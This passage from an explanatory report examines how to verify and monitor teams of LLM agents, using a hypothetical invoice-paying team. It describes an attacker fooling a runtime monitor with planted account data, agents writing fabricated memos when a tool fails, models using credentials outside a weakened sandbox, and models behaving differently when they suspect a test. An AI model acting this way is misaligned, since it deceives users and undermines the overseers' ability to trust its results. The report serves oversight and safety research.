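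They also modeled protocols joined by a shared bridge, and 20 of 21 safety conditions failed. Checking the protocols separately would not have detected any of these failures. If the invoice team starts exchanging messages with a bank's agents, the company should therefore check the combined system.

### Checking events as they happen

Runtime verification applies the rules to events in the running system. It tests the agents themselves, but only on what actually happens to them.

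In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing monitor to recorded attacks on agents. They wrote five general rules, such as one that forbids payment without earlier approval. The monitor flagged 71.8% of the attacks in one collection, STAC, and 70.1% of the successful attacks in another, AgentDojo, but it also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs.

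The problem arose largely because AgentDojo's user speaks only once, at the start, so none of the logged runs contains an approval. The rule therefore flagged every payment, and a simple list of risky actions would have worked just as well.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a narrower rule was more useful. The monitor flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account data. A real supplier's account number would be among past transactions, while an attacker's appeared only in the text of an email. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of 25 harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

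An attacker can also try to fool the monitor. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like account data, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by having the monitor trust only data returned by the agent's own lookups. The attack then never worked, and the rates of detection and false alarms did not change. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still fool the monitor.

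Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that agents do the work safely. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### Eight entries from the invoice log

Suppose the invoice team's log contains these entries:

| Entry | Term | Who | What happened |
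|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Finance officer | Granted agent 3, the lead, up to €25,000 until its term ends |
| 2 | 20 | Agent 3, lead | Assigned a €9,200 invoice to agent 5, with a grant of up to €20,000 |
| 3 | 20 | Agent 5, worker | Proposed paying it |
| 4 | 21 | Harness | Made agent 5 the lead and agent 3 a worker |
| 5 | 21 | Agent 5, lead | Told the reviewer that the supplier had confirmed its account |
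| 6 | 21 | Agent 6, reviewer | Approved the payment, citing entry 5 |
| 7 | 21 | Agent 7, auditor | Let the waiting period run out |
| 8 | 21 | Executor | Paid €9,200 |

A check of the five rules gives mixed results:

- **One lead per term:** The rule holds, with agent 3 leading in term 20 and agent 5 in term 21.
- **No self-approval:** Entry 6 breaks the rule. The proposer and approver have different names, but the reviewer relied on agent 5, which had proposed the payment.
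- **A valid grant:** This depends on when the grant has to be valid. It was valid when agent 5 made the proposal, but it expired with term 20, before the payment. The English rule doesn't specify which moment counts.
- **A new lead every 50 invoices:** Nothing here breaks the rule, but term 21 has only begun.
- **Three possible vetoes:** The log can't settle this. It doesn't show whether agent 3 would have given the invoice to another worker if agent 5 had refused it.

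The monitor can detect the self-approval only because the reviewer cited entry 5. If the log had recorded just the approval, the team would seem to have followed rule 2.

The order of log entries can also mislead. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives the example of an agent that merges code after learning that the code passed its tests, while a message about a later failure is still in transit. In a log ordered by sending time, the agent seems to have ignored the failure. Bollig's monitor evaluates the decision by the information that had reached the agent, and a proof checked in Lean shows that the method is correct. This assigns blame fairly, but it wouldn't recover a payment made before the auditor's freeze arrived. The executor should ask the auditor for its current decision before paying.

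### When the facts are in ordinary language

A monitor works best when the log puts each fact in its own field, but many facts appear only in messages and reports. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, use a language model to extract these facts and a solver, a program that applies logic to them, to reach the verdict. FormalJudge has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions.
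2. Ordinary code reads structured data such as prices. A language model answers the other questions, seeing only the relevant part of the record.
3. The system writes the facts and rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs.
4. A solver called Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for no more than $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but books a hotel stay that starts on March 15 and a flight that lands on March 16. The solver finds that the trip is within budget but breaks the date rule.

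The same example contains a translation error. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the arrival date, but the formal rule also accepts later dates, so a booking from March 20 would pass.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues tested FormalJudge on three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers harmful actions, VitaBench covers users' requirements in tasks such as ordering food, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results when a tool fails. These are the average accuracies across seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judging model throughout:

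| Benchmark | Model judges directly | Model writes a Python check | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The paper reports an average gain of 16.6% over direct judging, though the scores in its main table give a gain of 17.7 percentage points. FormalJudge also helped small models judge larger ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model extracting the facts, it was more than 90% accurate at detecting deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent.

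The accuracy figures mostly measure agreement with other models. Three leading models voted on the correct labels, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge. On Deceivers, the benchmark where the gain was largest, a run counted as deceptive if the agent's tools were broken and it gave a full answer without disclosing the problem. One of FormalJudge's rules is almost identical. The results are therefore good evidence that a solver applies a known definition consistently, but weaker evidence that it would catch a kind of deception nobody had defined.

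In one Deceivers task, an agent had to summarize ethical dilemmas from a PDF that its tool couldn't open. It wrote a polished memo about three dilemmas anyway. FormalJudge extracted the facts that the tool had failed, the answer was substantial and the agent had not disclosed the problem. The solver classified the agent as deceptive, while a model judging directly classified it as honest.

If the extracting model had wrongly recorded that the agent disclosed the problem, the solver would have produced an equally valid proof that this rule was satisfied. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues attribute most remaining errors to breaking down the request and extracting the facts. The extracting model still reads text that the agent wrote, so only the solver is immune to persuasion, although they describe the whole design that way. FormalJudge uses 15 facts to detect deception. If each were right 99% of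 the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be right only 86% of the time.

The invoice company would face the same problem if the extracting model took the lead's note as proof that the supplier had confirmed its account. Checking whether a clerk had recorded a call to the supplier would be safer.

### Causing faults on purpose

Some faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them deliberately, for example by stopping the lead agent halfway through an invoice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each fault with the expected response, such as reassigning a crashed agent's task. Jing's tests of deliberate faults and bypass attempts exposed defects that design review had missed.

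In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents working on 100 tasks, including web administration and programming. They also ran the same tasks without these faults for comparison. With faults, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, hierarchical teams in 3.2%, and teams working in a fixed sequence in 3.3%.

This isn't strong evidence against hierarchy. The flat team was the fixed sequence plus one link that sent the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. Nearly all of its advantage came when the fault affected the handover of that evidence. When the fault came earlier, success rates differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. A hierarchy could also have a second path if the worker sent its original message to both the lead and the reviewer.

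Failures that give no immediate sign are more worrying, and they made up 20.7% of the failures with complete records. That share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with some of its content missing, while a failure to deliver the final evidence was always noticeable. The invoice company should therefore test what happens when a worker's warning disappears from an otherwise normal message, as well as when an agent crashes.

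These tests cover only the faults that someone thought to cause. A team might handle a lost message and a change of lead separately but fail when both happen at once.

### What 300 clean runs show

The invoice team could follow all five rules and still pay forged invoices, because none of the rules requires the reviewer to judge well. The company can test the reviewer's judgment by changing one input at a time, as RI-Bench does. For example, the company could show the reviewer the same invoice several times with the lead's assurance about the account and several times without it. If the reviewer usually approves only when the assurance is there, the assurance is affecting its decision. This test identifies a cause but doesn't show how often the problem will occur in real work.

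To estimate that, the company needs many runs. If each run has a probability $p$ of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.00994,$$

or about 1%. At 200 invoices a week, that still allows two violations a week. As a shortcut, the bound is about $3/n$ for $n$ clean runs, so showing that violations happen less than once in 10,000 invoices takes about 30,000 clean runs.

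Repeating the same tests provides less information than running new ones. If the company runs 30 invoices ten times each, and the reviewer always makes the same decision on the same invoice, it has only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then 9.5%. The test invoices also need to resemble the real ones, which is hard when a fraudster can design an invoice to exploit whatever the tests left out.

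### When agents suspect a test

The 1% bound also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as at work. Current models often suspect they are in a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

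Counting these remarks understates the problem. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes significant evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

An experiment with an older model shows that this awareness can affect behavior. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognizing artificial situations. The model then misbehaved more in some cases but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

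Good results from newer models are hard to interpret for the same reason. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 may be much safer, but some of the difference could come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

Suppose the reviewer recognizes 80% of test invoices and checks those perfectly, but never suspects that a real invoice is a test. Then only 60 of the 300 clean runs are evidence of its normal behavior, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 4.9%. If it recognizes every test, the runs provide no bound. The company can't correct for this without knowing how many tests the reviewer recognized.

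Planting altered copies of real invoices in the ordinary queue would make tests harder for an agent to recognize. Runtime checks can block a forbidden payment whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting an agent's caution according to its results in use. Several overseers score each possible action, and a setting $\lambda$ determines how much their concerns count. After each action, the system updates it:

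$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

In the simplest case, $\ell_t$ is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate of bad outcomes, and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. Caution rises after a bad outcome and falls slightly after a good one. If a safe fallback is always available, this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below $\alpha$, even if the runs aren't independent or the agent's behavior changes. But the system has to learn the outcome of each action, and a company may not discover a fraud for weeks. A target of 1% would still let some irreversible payments through, so the method is better suited to mistakes the company can undo.

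No single method covers everything the company wants to know about the invoice team:

| Property | Most useful methods | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most one lead per term | Proof about the voting rules, model checking of handovers | The harness may not follow the rules after a crash |
| No self-approval, even through another agent | Runtime check of each approval | The log may not show whose word the reviewer relied on |
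| A valid human grant behind every payment | Authorization proof, runtime check before payment | An action may bypass the check, or the rule may not specify when the grant must be valid |
| A new lead at least every 50 invoices | Runtime count of invoices | The new lead may make the same mistakes |
| At least three agents able to stop each payment | Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm, fault injection that disables two of the agents | The remaining agent may not recognize a forged invoice |
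| Careful review of each invoice | Tests that change one input, errors planted in real work | The reviewer may behave differently when it suspects a test |
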